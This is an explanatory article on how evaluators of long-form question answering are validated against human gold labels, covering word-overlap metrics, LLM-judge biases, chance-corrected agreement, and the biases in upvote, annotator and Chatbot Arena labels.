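# What counts as gold when validating evaluators of open-ended long-form answers

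## How an evaluator of long answers is tested against human labels

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question with a paragraph or more of text, where many different answers can be good. To improve a system for this task, developers must be able to tell better answers from worse ones. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so they leave much of the work to evaluators, which are programs that score or compare answers. Because evaluators can also be wrong, researchers usually check how often their choices match human labels, which they call "gold".

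In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), physics experts disagreed about two answers to a question from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, which asked how a loudspeaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. One answer begins by denying that speakers do this. The other describes a shorter wave being pushed into a steady ocean wave so that the two merge into a new pattern, and says that sound waves combine in a similar way. One expert chose the first answer because ocean waves and sound waves are physically different kinds of wave. Another chose the second because the comparison makes the idea easy to follow.

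Nobody can write an answer key for this question, because it would have to list every acceptable explanation, at every level of detail, with every workable analogy. The same is true of most long-form questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) defines a long-form question as one that expresses a single information need and calls for several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description. This definition excludes questions that a single fact or a yes or no would settle, which are the ones that could have an answer key.

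### Why researchers gave up on word overlap

The first substitute for an answer key was a reference answer written by a person. ROUGE, a metric from summarization research, compares a new answer with the reference by counting the words they share. The ROUGE-L variant finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, had good reason to favor this metric because their own system led the public leaderboard for ELI5, a dataset built from the same Reddit forum. They tested two strategies that make no attempt to answer the question. One copied the question five times, and the other returned a random answer from the training data. On the test set, the copied question scored 16.9 and the random answer 15.5, while RAG, a published system that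 retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, scored 14.1.

ROUGE-L also ranked human answers below a system's, although people preferred the human ones. Krishna and colleagues scored the longest human answer to each validation question against the other human answers. These answers scored 21.2, while their own system scored 24.4. When volunteers compared answers from the two sources, they preferred the human one 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with ties making up the rest. The human score may be low partly because Reddit users can read earlier answers and avoid repeating them. ROUGE-L is still unreliable, though, because it also scores a copy of the question above a real system's answer.

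Xu and colleagues later tested ROUGE directly on pairs of answers. It gave a higher score to the answer that people preferred in 58% of the team's own expert-labelled pairs and in 43% to 53% of pairs from four other collections. Random guessing would be right about half the time. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings instead of exact words, ranged from 46% to 61%.

Krishna and colleagues found human evaluation difficult but concluded that it was necessary. Most of their annotators were computer science graduate students, who often did not know the subject and struggled to judge whether a technical answer was correct. Human preference still became the standard because there was nothing better.

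### Three kinds of evaluator

Text metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore compute a score by a fixed procedure, usually from the answer and a reference. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) compares automatic metrics with human ratings of 2,079 answers and finds that these metrics can be biased by an answer's style, its length, and the category of the question.

A preference model learns from preference pairs, each of which holds a question, two answers and a label for the better one. It gives each answer a single score, s1 and s2, and turns the scores into a probability that the first answer is better:

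exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the probability that people choose the higher-scoring one is about 0.73. Training adjusts the model so that the answers people chose get the higher scores. Xu and colleagues trained one such model on about 9,000 comparisons collected for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and composed long answers from what it found.

An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to choose the better answer or give a score, and it needs no special training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

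The same study shows why a judge should be tested before anyone relies on it. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The changed verdicts show position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. In another test, they padded answers by repeating a list in different words, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. Those models are long out of date, but a later model, GPT-4o, showed the same weakness in tests by Jahan and colleagues. It disagreed with the human choice on 419 pairs and picked the longer answer in 248 of them.

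Mistakes of this kind spread beyond evaluation because, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, developers also use LLM judges to train models and label data. Training on the scores of a judge that favors padded answers will produce models that pad their answers.

### The test, step by step

A researcher first collects questions with two answers each. The answers may both come from people, both from models, or one from each, and the mix affects the result. On the human-versus-model pairs from Krishna and colleagues, a rule that always chooses the human answer is right 81% of the time. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) deliberately made the pairs hard by choosing human answers with close scores or upvotes and models of similar rank.

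The next step is to assign each pair a gold label, which requires deciding how to handle ties. Xu and colleagues dropped them. Fan and colleagues kept "tie" as a third label, but the LLM judges they examined rarely used it correctly. The best of them recognized 9.2% of the ties in English and 14.6% in Chinese. The same judge can therefore look better or worse depending on how researchers handle ties.

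The evaluator then receives the question and both answers, without the label, and makes its choice. Careful researchers run an LLM judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times, and otherwise called it a tie.

What remains is counting. Agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is a simple share, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives it in this form:

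agreement = pairs on which evaluator and gold label match / all pairs

Suppose an evaluator and a set of gold labels produce these invented results on 100 pairs:

| | Gold label: first answer | Gold label: second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator picks first | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Evaluator picks second | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They match on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, so agreement is 70%. But in this set the first answer is the better one 60% of the time, and a program that always picked the first answer would score 60% while knowing nothing. Cohen's kappa removes the part of the agreement that chance would produce. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula:

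κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.70. Pe is the agreement expected if the evaluator and the labels were independent but each kept its overall rate of choosing the first answer. Both would choose the first answer in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of pairs and the second in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so Pe is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the evaluator's agreement with the labels is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect. For the program that always picks the first answer, Po and Pe are both 0.60 and kappa is 0.

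If the researcher shuffles the answers so that the gold label falls on the first one exactly half the time, Pe is 0.5 no matter how often the evaluator picks the first answer, and kappa equals twice the agreement minus one. An agreement of 70% then gives a kappa of 0.40, and 80% gives 0.60. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these cut-offs are a convention with no evidence behind them.

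Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters by counting, for each item, the share of rater pairs who agree.

Correcting for chance can lower measured agreement considerably. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions for chatbots on which Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a raw agreement of 0.827 between MT-Bench's human judges, but a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of only 0.478.

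Comparing an evaluator with simple baselines is a further safeguard. On the expert-labelled pairs of Xu and colleagues, always choosing the longer answer gives 68% agreement with the experts, who agreed with one another 80% of the time. The best trained evaluator reached 69%, which would look like a modest success without the baseline but is only one point better than choosing by length. Jahan and colleagues report a similarly small gap on a much larger mixture of data, where GPT-4o reached 69.4% and a plain linear model using nine ratings of answer quality reached 68.3%. Any claim that a small evaluator matches or beats GPT-4 rests on comparisons like these.

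### Where the gold labels come from

All of this arithmetic treats the gold label as correct. The labels have five main sources:

- Upvotes: the forum answer with the higher vote score counts as the better one.
- Paid annotators: workers without special training in the subject compare two answers for a fee.
- Site visitors: users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer.
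- Experts: people with a degree or working experience in the field choose an answer and may explain why.
- References or rubrics: annotators check both answers against a model answer or a list of criteria.

Expert judgments cost far more than upvotes, which researchers only have to download. Xu and colleagues paid $845 for 260 expert judgments, and the experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Jahan and colleagues combined votes from forums and site visitors with paid and expert judgments into 1.3 million preference pairs, and called them all human preference. Pooling them assumes that a Reddit vote measures the same thing as an expert's judgment.

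### Reliability and validity

A gold label can be unreliable, meaning that it would change if someone collected it again. It can also be invalid, meaning that it does not reflect the quality of the answer. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

Annotators who always chose the longer answer would agree perfectly with one another (a kappa of 1) and give the same labels a month later, but their labels would still be a poor measure of quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use the image of a thermometer welded to a fixed reading, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't measure the temperature. Adding annotators helps when their errors are random. If unbiased annotators recognized the better answer 65% of the time and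 otherwise erred at random, any one label would be unreliable, but the majority of a large group would nearly always be right. More votes don't correct a bias that all the voters share, and may even make it look like consensus.

Unreliable labels also limit the score that even a perfect evaluator could reach, a limit known as the noise ceiling. Invalid labels, by contrast, can let an evaluator score well by sharing their bias. To test whether five public label sets allow this, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that saw only the surface form of the two answers. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. An evaluator could therefore get two thirds of those votes right without judging the content. This does not prove that the voters went by appearances, since good answers may also tend to be longer or better laid out.

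The distinction applies to evaluators as well as to labels. Chen and colleagues say a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality and change it when an edit does. They tested how well seven LLM judges could tell whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. At matched settings, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them, so they would have passed a test of consistency alone.

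Much of the field treats agreement with human labels as filling this gap. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight LLM judges, lists accuracy and Cohen's kappa as its measures of "judgment validity". Chehbouni and colleagues object that this reasoning works only if the human judgments are themselves valid. Correlating a new instrument with an old one is an accepted method in the social sciences, but the old one must already have been validated.

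## Upvotes as labels, and what besides quality moves them

Forum readers upvote an answer because it helped them, amused them or seemed right, and nobody checks that they read the competing answers first. An upvote label treats the answer with the higher total as the better one, so it is valid only to the extent that totals reflect the content of the answers. Totals also depend on where an answer appears on the page, who wrote it and how many votes it already has, and several experiments have measured the size of these effects.

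### From vote totals to preference pairs

The ELI5 dataset stores Reddit answers with their scores. A Reddit comment starts with a score of 1, gains a point for each upvote and loses one for each downvote. Answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, start at 0. The simplest way to turn scores into labels is to compare every pair of answers to the same question and label the higher-scoring one as preferred, so a question with four answers yields six pairs.

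Some of those pairs differ by only one or two votes, so researchers may require a minimum gap. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) takes its upvote data from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, averaging about 3.4 answers per question. The filter keeps a post only if it has at least two answers, one of them with positive upvotes, and at least one pair in which one answer has 30% more upvotes than the other.

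A percentage gap protects against chance only when there are many votes. Suppose 23 readers each upvote one of two equally good answers by tossing a coin. They will split 13 to 10, or more unevenly, about 68% of the time, so a 30% lead is weak evidence that one answer is better. If 2,300 readers do the same, a split as uneven as 1,300 to 1,000 will almost never occur. Even with that many votes, the gap protects against chance only if readers vote independently.

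Small gaps, like those Fan and colleagues sought for their hard pairs, also make an upvote label less certain to identify the better answer.

### The timing rule

An early answer has longer to collect votes, so if readers like two answers equally, the older one will usually have the higher score. To deal with this, the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built from 18 Reddit forums, includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later and so had less time to collect votes.

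Suppose someone posts a question at 9:00 and receives these four answers (the times and scores are invented):

| Answer | Time posted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:10 | 40 |
| B | 10:30 | 95 |
| C | 13:00 | 60 |
| D | 15:00 | 12 |

Labelling by score alone would give six pairs. The timing rule keeps only two, B over A and C over A, but these labels are more trustworthy. B also outscores C, but it had two and a half hours longer to collect votes, so the rule drops that pair. It drops all three pairs with D for the same reason, even though 12 votes against 95 may well reflect a real difference in quality.

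One line of SHP's documentation reverses the rule, stating that the preferred comment came "no later than" the other. The introduction describes the preferred comment as the later one, which matches a data field that counts the seconds from the other comment to the preferred one.

SHP also requires the question to have a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2. It excludes comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. These conditions leave 385,563 pairs. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has more than a million pairs.

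In one example from the documentation, a cook asks how to take 10 pounds of raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. The other says that raspberry stains on a dress will fade within weeks. The enzyme comment scored 340 and was posted two seconds after the other, which is enough to satisfy the rule. The label is sensible, but the stain comment still scored 166 without answering the question.

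The rule removes the advantage of longer exposure but not the other influences on votes. Suppose B had 22 votes at noon and A had 20. On a site that lists answers by score, B then moved above A, and readers who stopped after the first answer saw only B. That two-vote lead could account for most of the final 55-vote gap. A later answer can also overtake an earlier one because its author is well known or because it contains a good joke.

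Upvotes also depend on the audience's taste. According to Stanford's documentation, the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, most comments cite no sources, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

The rule may introduce a small bias of its own. The preferred comment in every pair it keeps is the later one, so wording that suggests a comment was posted later, such as a remark about what the other replies got wrong, could help an evaluator guess the label.

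### Where an answer appears on the page

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, measured position bias by shuffling real answers. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, ten questions each from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English. For each question, the workers were asked to choose the most correct answer from a list of two or eight.

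One group of 270 workers saw the answers in random order with no scores. Another group of 228 saw the answers listed from highest to lowest score, and believed each score showed how many people had chosen that answer before. The scores were random numbers generated separately for each worker, so the order had nothing to do with quality in either group, and a preference for the top of the list could only be bias.

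When workers could see scores, they chose an answer from the top half of the list 58% of the time with two answers and 68% of the time with eight. Without bias, both figures would be 50%. Workers who saw no scores also favored the top of a list of eight, though less strongly. With two answers, they chose the second more often, which Burghardt and colleagues could not explain.

The scores had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for position. They seem to have worked by directing attention, since workers moved the mouse over the lower answers 5% less often when scores were visible. But the page sorted answers by score, so the experiment could not fully separate the effect of a high score from that of a high position.

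Until August 2009, Stack Exchange sites listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. After that, they listed them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues compared about 200,000 votes from before the change with about 2.8 million from after it, all on Stack Overflow, the programming site. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to receive the vote when the site always listed it above a newer answer with the same score than when the order was random.

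That 30% understates the effect of swapping two answers. With 15 answers on the page, the older of two tied answers had about a 0.45 probability of receiving the vote when it always came first, and about 0.35 when the order was random. Random order put it first half the time, so its probability when it came second must have been about 0.25 to give an average of 0.35. Moving down one place would cut its chance of the vote from about 0.45 to 0.25, with the same text and the same score.

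This estimate assumes that voters before and after the change were otherwise alike, although the site grew a lot in those years. An earlier analysis of the same change, by Oktay, Taylor and Jensen in 2010, found no significant position bias. It apparently pooled all the votes, whereas Burghardt and colleagues separated them by the number of answers on the page. The bias grows with that number.

In 790,000 votes on two-answer pages from Stack Exchange's non-technical sites, each position received almost the same share of votes as in the experiment. If quality strongly guided forum voters, the top answer should do better on the forum, where the order partly reflects quality, than in the experiment, which shuffled the answers. It did do better on pages with eight answers. The comparison is loose, however, because the workers had to choose an answer to every question, while forum readers can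 choose whether to vote.

### The author's reputation and earlier votes

Popularity bias, the tendency of votes to follow earlier votes or the author's standing, is hard to measure from a site's records. Stack Exchange shows an author's badges beside each answer, and answers by people with many badges get more votes. Voters may be impressed by the badges, or able people may both earn badges and write better answers. Comparing votes for authors with and without badges does not separate these explanations.

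Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, used instrumental variables, a method from economics, to separate the effect of quality on votes from the effects of voter biases. They illustrate the method with the effect of education on earnings. College graduates earn more, but perhaps partly because more able people go to college. People who grow up near a college are more likely to attend one. If living nearby affects earnings in no other way, researchers can use distance from a college as the instrument to separate the effect of college from the effect of ability.

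For badges, the instrument was the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered. Someone who happened to answer widely viewed questions collects more votes and badges than an equally able person who answered obscure ones. The first stage predicts each author's badge count from that popularity, and the second estimates how the votes on a new answer change with the predicted count. Both stages control for the new question's popularity.

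Dev and colleagues applied this method to about 1.9 million answers on three Stack Exchange sites, for English, mathematics and computer use. Gold badges, the rarest kind, had the largest effect. On the mathematics site, the coefficient was 0.179 for gold and 0.090 for silver. An ordinary regression, which cannot separate the effect of badges from that of ability, gave 0.113 for gold. The numerical reputation score, also displayed, had only a small effect.

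The analysis added one to both badges and votes, then took logarithms. A coefficient of 0.179 therefore means that going from no gold badges to one multiplies the answer's score plus one by 2^0.179, or about 1.13. An answer that would score 9 if its author had no gold badges would score about 10.3 with one badge and about 17.6 with 31. One badge could thus decide which answer in a close pair scores higher, and many badges could decide a pair that passes a 30% filter.

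The same method can separate the effect of early votes from that of position. Dev and colleagues treated the first 5% of the votes on a question's answers as early, and estimated how an answer's early score and position affected its later votes. As instruments, they used how soon after the question an answer arrived and whether it was the first, second or third answer.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variables | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variables |
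|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.803 | 0.442 | 0.215 | 0.401 |
| Mathematics | 0.802 | 0.359 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| Computer use | 1.814 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 1.209 |

An ordinary regression overstates how much early votes raise later ones. Good answers attract votes both early and late, which can look like herding, in which voters follow earlier voters. The corrected estimate is about half as large on every site, so early votes still have some effect. The correction nearly doubles the estimated effect of position on the English site and hardly changes it on the mathematics site.

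All of these figures assume that the instrument affects votes only through the influence under study, which no data can test. This assumption may not hold, because an excellent answer can draw readers to a question, so the popularity of the questions an author has previously answered can partly reflect the author's ability. Fast answers may also differ in quality from slow ones, and on Stack Overflow, people with high reputations tend to answer first. Dev and colleagues adjusted for reputation but concede that it is an imperfect measure of expertise.

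*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, *Science*, 2013) avoided this problem by randomly assigning the first vote, so comment quality could not explain why some comments started with an advantage. Stanford's SHP documentation cites the paper as evidence that a high score makes further upvotes more likely, and warns that SHP's labels may therefore differ from those that independent voters would give.

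This seems to conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiment, in which scores had no significant effect of their own, but the tasks differ. Workers had to compare answers to pick one from a list, while a forum reader can upvote a popular comment without looking at any others.

### Accepted answers and long answers

On Stack Exchange, the asker can mark one answer as accepted, and some researchers have used acceptance as their standard of quality. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, found reasons to prefer votes. They analyzed 23 million votes from 250 communities and estimated how well a dozen features of an answer predict whether someone will vote for or accept it.

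An answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words were the strongest predictors of votes and acceptance. Both mattered more for acceptance than for votes, and more on pages with many answers. Askers may know less than voters, who need a reputation above 15 to vote. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2, so the two standards would often give the same pair different labels.

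Acceptance also affects votes. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, especially on pages with many answers. The text may not have changed, but the page now showed a mark of approval beside it. A researcher who uses votes to avoid the askers' bias still picks up some of it.

*The Myopia of Crowds* found that the reputation score of an answer's author had little effect. This is consistent with Dev and colleagues' finding that badges matter more than the score, since *The Myopia of Crowds* measured only the score. Its analysis is observational and cannot fully separate an answer's quality from its prominence. A long answer may attract votes because it takes up more of the screen or because it explains more. Total word count had a slightly negative effect once the model included word share, which suggests that voters respond to an answer's prominence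 among competing answers rather than to length in general.

An evaluator receives only the question and two answers, without badges or page positions, so the votes these attract act mostly as noise and lower the agreement of good and bad evaluators alike. Length and humor, however, are part of the text, so an evaluator that favors longer or funnier answers can agree more often with upvote labels without being any better at judging content.

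### Reddit scores and independent choices

The most direct check on votes is to show people the same items without scores or rankings and ask which they prefer. Glenski and colleagues did this with an internet game called *GuessTheKarma*, in which players compared 400 pairs of images from Reddit. Dev and colleagues report that Reddit scores were poor predictors of the players' choices.

The result only partly applies to written answers. People can compare two images at a glance, so the players' choices were probably close to their real preferences. Comparing two explanations takes reading and some knowledge, and independent judges of text often disagree. Low agreement between votes and independent choices would therefore be harder to interpret for text than for images.

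Votes on two answers to one question should also be somewhat more comparable than votes on two images posted separately, because the answers share a page while the images can reach quite different audiences. However, Glenski and colleagues found in earlier work that most Reddit users do not read the articles they vote on. Comments can be read without an extra click, but a long one still takes patience. *GuessTheKarma* shows that a Reddit score can be a poor guide to what people prefer when they choose alone, but it does not provide an error rate for upvote labels on text.

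### Recovering quality from votes

If bias follows a pattern, a model might be able to correct for it. Lee, Jin and Mimno attempted this in 2016 with the Chinese Voting Process, a model that reconstructs the order in which votes arrived and weights each vote by the situation in which it was cast. An upvote for an answer that already has a large majority in its favor is weaker evidence of quality than an upvote for an unpopular one. The model then estimates the quality that best fits the whole sequence of votes.

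Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, argue that this model corrects for herding but has no explicit way to remove position bias from its estimates. They also argue that the method of Dev and colleagues cannot fully separate herding from position. Their own model, Counterfactual Voting Adjustment, handles both at once by asking how people would have voted if every answer had appeared in the same position with the same earlier votes. It gives the probability that a vote is an upvote as

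P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. q is the quality of the answer, R the share of upvotes among its earlier votes, L its length relative to the other answers, and D its position on the page, counting from 1 at the top. The weights λ, ν and β measure how strongly voters respond to earlier votes, length and position. The position term is β/2 for the top answer, β/3 for the second and β/4 for the third, so each step down the page changes the term less than the one before.

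After fitting the model, Liu and colleagues estimate quality by averaging its predictions over the same range of positions and earlier votes for every answer. In an invented example, two answers receive three upvotes each, but one is always above the other. The model estimates a quality of 0.466 for the upper answer and 0.486 for the lower one, which earned its votes in a worse position. In another example, one answer receives three upvotes and then three downvotes, while the other receives alternating upvotes and downvotes. Both end with a score of zero, but the first gets the lower estimate, −0.146 against −0.118, because its downvotes went against a clear majority of upvotes.

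The correction makes the strong assumption that only features a reader notices before reading can influence both an answer's circumstances and the next vote. The model includes just one such feature, relative length, and leaves out the author's badges. Liu and colleagues also assume that the quality a voter perceives affects that vote and none of the earlier ones, which is hard to accept if quality is a property of the text that all the voters have read. Finally, the records contain only the votes that people cast, so they miss anyone who reads an answer, finds it useless and moves on without voting.

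Liu and colleagues first tested the model on simulated votes, for which they knew the true quality. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. If there are no ties, the share in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2. On simulated data resembling the politics site, the ranking by votes had a tau of 0.378 with true quality, which means it ordered 69% of pairs correctly. The Chinese Voting Process and the new model both reached 74%. But Liu and colleagues generated the votes from their own model, so the test shows only that the model can recover quality when its assumptions hold.

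Real answers have no known true quality, so they used two substitutes. One was the sentiment of the comments that readers left under each answer. The other was a helpfulness score from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the question, the answer and its comments. The table converts tau into approximate agreement with the GPT-4o ranking on four of the sites:

| Stack Exchange site | Raw votes | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment |
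|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 54% | 61% | 63% |
| Ask Ubuntu | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| MathOverflow | 55% | 51% | 57% |
| Code Golf Meta | 59% | 58% | 58% |

The new model did better than both raw votes and the older model in 75% of the 120 largest communities, and in 74% when comment sentiment was the standard. The gains are small, and on some sites, such as Code Golf Meta, the correction makes the match slightly worse. Even corrected votes often disagree with GPT-4o, though this may be because GPT-4o misjudges the answers.

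Both standards are open to doubt. Commenters see the same scores and the same order as voters, so their opinions are not independent of either. Liu and colleagues justify using GPT-4o by citing a study in which GPT-4 did well on NQ-Open, but that benchmark consists of short factual questions, and long explanations pose a different problem. Using the corrected votes to test LLM judges would also be circular. If researchers accept a correction because it brings the labels closer to one LLM judge, a high score for a similar judge proves little.

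A single correction may not suit every forum. Liu and colleagues found that mathematics communities follow the majority closely but are less sensitive to an answer's position, while the politics and philosophy sites show the opposite pattern. Dev and colleagues estimated that gold badges have about twice the effect on the English site that they have on the mathematics site. A benchmark that pools many forums therefore mixes labels with different biases.

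### The case for upvotes

Upvotes have advantages as labels. They cost little, which helps make possible collections as large as that of Jahan and colleagues. The questions come from people who wanted to know the answer. A popular answer also has many more readers than any panel of annotators could provide, and on specialist sites some of those readers know the subject well.

There is also good evidence that voters respond to the text. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Burghardt and colleagues averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions where it appeared. The group that saw random scores and the group that saw none largely agreed on which answers were better, with correlations of 0.67 for lists of two and 0.80 for lists of eight. Position strongly affected individual choices, but averaging over positions revealed a shared preference. Forums do not shuffle their answers this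 way, so their vote totals reflect both that preference and position bias.

Votes also match independent judgments more often than chance. Experts preferred the higher-voted answer 62.4% of the time in one comparison, and annotators preferred the top-voted answer to the worst-voted one 79.1% of the time in another. The two comparisons used different raters and answer pairs, but the figures are consistent with the expectation that labels are more reliable when the gap in votes is wide.

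The labels are not pure noise, because models can learn to predict them from text alone. A preference model trained on SHP agrees with 72% to 73% of the labels in its test set, and with 65% to 80% on individual forums. This is limited evidence that the labels are valid, because the model learns whatever in a text attracts votes, including jokes. Stanford's documentation says that a model trained on one forum does poorly on an unrelated one, so some of what it learns is the taste of a particular audience.

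On SHP's cooking forum, accuracy on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5 improved when training used only pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other, with no more than five pairs from each post. For evaluation, the documentation recommends reporting agreement separately for each score ratio instead of as one overall figure. If an evaluator's agreement is low only where the scores are close, uncertain labels may be the reason. If it stays near 50% even where one answer has several times as many votes as the other, close scores cannot explain the failure, and researchers need to find out whether the evaluator misjudged the answers or the voters rewarded something other than quality.

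## Paid annotators, site visitors and the majority vote

Raters who see two answers side by side, without scores or authors' names, can't follow earlier votes or reward a famous author, so their labels avoid much of what distorts upvotes. But the result still depends on how researchers set up the task. They decide whether to give raters detailed instructions or leave them to their own standards, and whether to require a winner, allow ties, or offer a scale from "much better" to "much worse". They also decide how many people judge each pair and how to screen out careless raters.

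OpenAI's WebGPT project and the website Chatbot Arena made nearly opposite choices. Both sets of labels are still used. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, includes labels for 4,000 pairs from each in its reference set.

### Paid workers who see the sources

For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected 21,548 comparisons, 98% of them on ELI5 questions, and released 19,578. Each comparison was between two model-written answers, which came with passages the models had quoted from the web. The project's 56 freelancers earned an hourly wage and usually had a university degree. Applicants first worked a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. Five people supplied about half of the project's data, which included both comparisons and example answers, so the labels may heavily reflect the habits of a few workers.

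One comparison took about ten minutes. The worker read the question, the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. After doing the same for the second answer, the worker compared the two on points such as coherence and gave an overall rating on a five-point scale, with "Equally good" in the middle. For most of the project, however, workers had to give only the overall rating in nine comparisons out of ten, so many labels may rest on a quicker reading than the full procedure involves.

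Nakano and colleagues asked workers to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, rather than find out whether it was true, because they thought independent research would be difficult and subjective. Their criteria listed unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. Workers could therefore prefer a false statement with a respectable source to a true one without a source. An evaluator that receives only the two texts also lacks the evidence the workers used to choose between them.

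To measure reliability, the researchers judged about 100 pairs themselves and gave the same pairs to all the workers. Two workers agreed 73% of the time, and a worker and a researcher agreed 74% of the time. Both figures count half credit when one person called the answers equal and the other picked a winner. Outside such checks, each pair received only one judgment.

Nakano and colleagues hired new workers to compare WebGPT's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers, removing the references and giving much shorter instructions. The workers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers 69% of the time. The researchers trusted this result less than those from the longer procedure, partly because short instructions make it harder to know what standard the workers applied.

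### Visitors who vote on their own questions

Chatbot Arena gives its raters no standard for judging answers. A visitor asks two unnamed models a question, reads their replies, can continue the chat, and then votes that the first is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of more than 3 million votes.

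Site visitors know what they wanted from an answer, while paid annotators have to guess. But visitors who ask a question because they don't know the answer can't easily spot mistakes in the one they get.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge a sample of battles again, using a search engine to verify facts. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was one of the two models in every battle. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed:

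| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Visitors and expert 1 | Visitors and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues call the agreement between visitors and experts high. They say it was lower than the agreement between experts mostly because visitors overlooked factual errors. But Expert 1 preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama in 89.4% of these battles, so a program that always chose GPT-4-Turbo would have matched this expert more often than the visitors did.

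Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of the same battles. If every battle had a winner, two people choosing independently at these rates would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or 74.6%, of cases. Visitors agreed with expert 1 in 72.8% of cases, so kappa is slightly negative. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.42 for visitors and expert 2 on the GPT-3.5 battles, and 0.51 for the two experts on the Llama battles. Counting ties separately would change these values, but much of the raw agreement clearly results from the strength of one model.

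*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed Arena's vote log from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% rated both answers bad. A benchmark that keeps only pairs with a winner therefore drops more than a third of the votes. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes that the study followed over time.

Those 1.26 million votes compared models whose versions never changed. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs of models that visitors judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared when Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared each voter's votes only with that voter's earlier ones, so a changing audience cannot fully explain it. People seem to have become harder to satisfy as they got used to better models.

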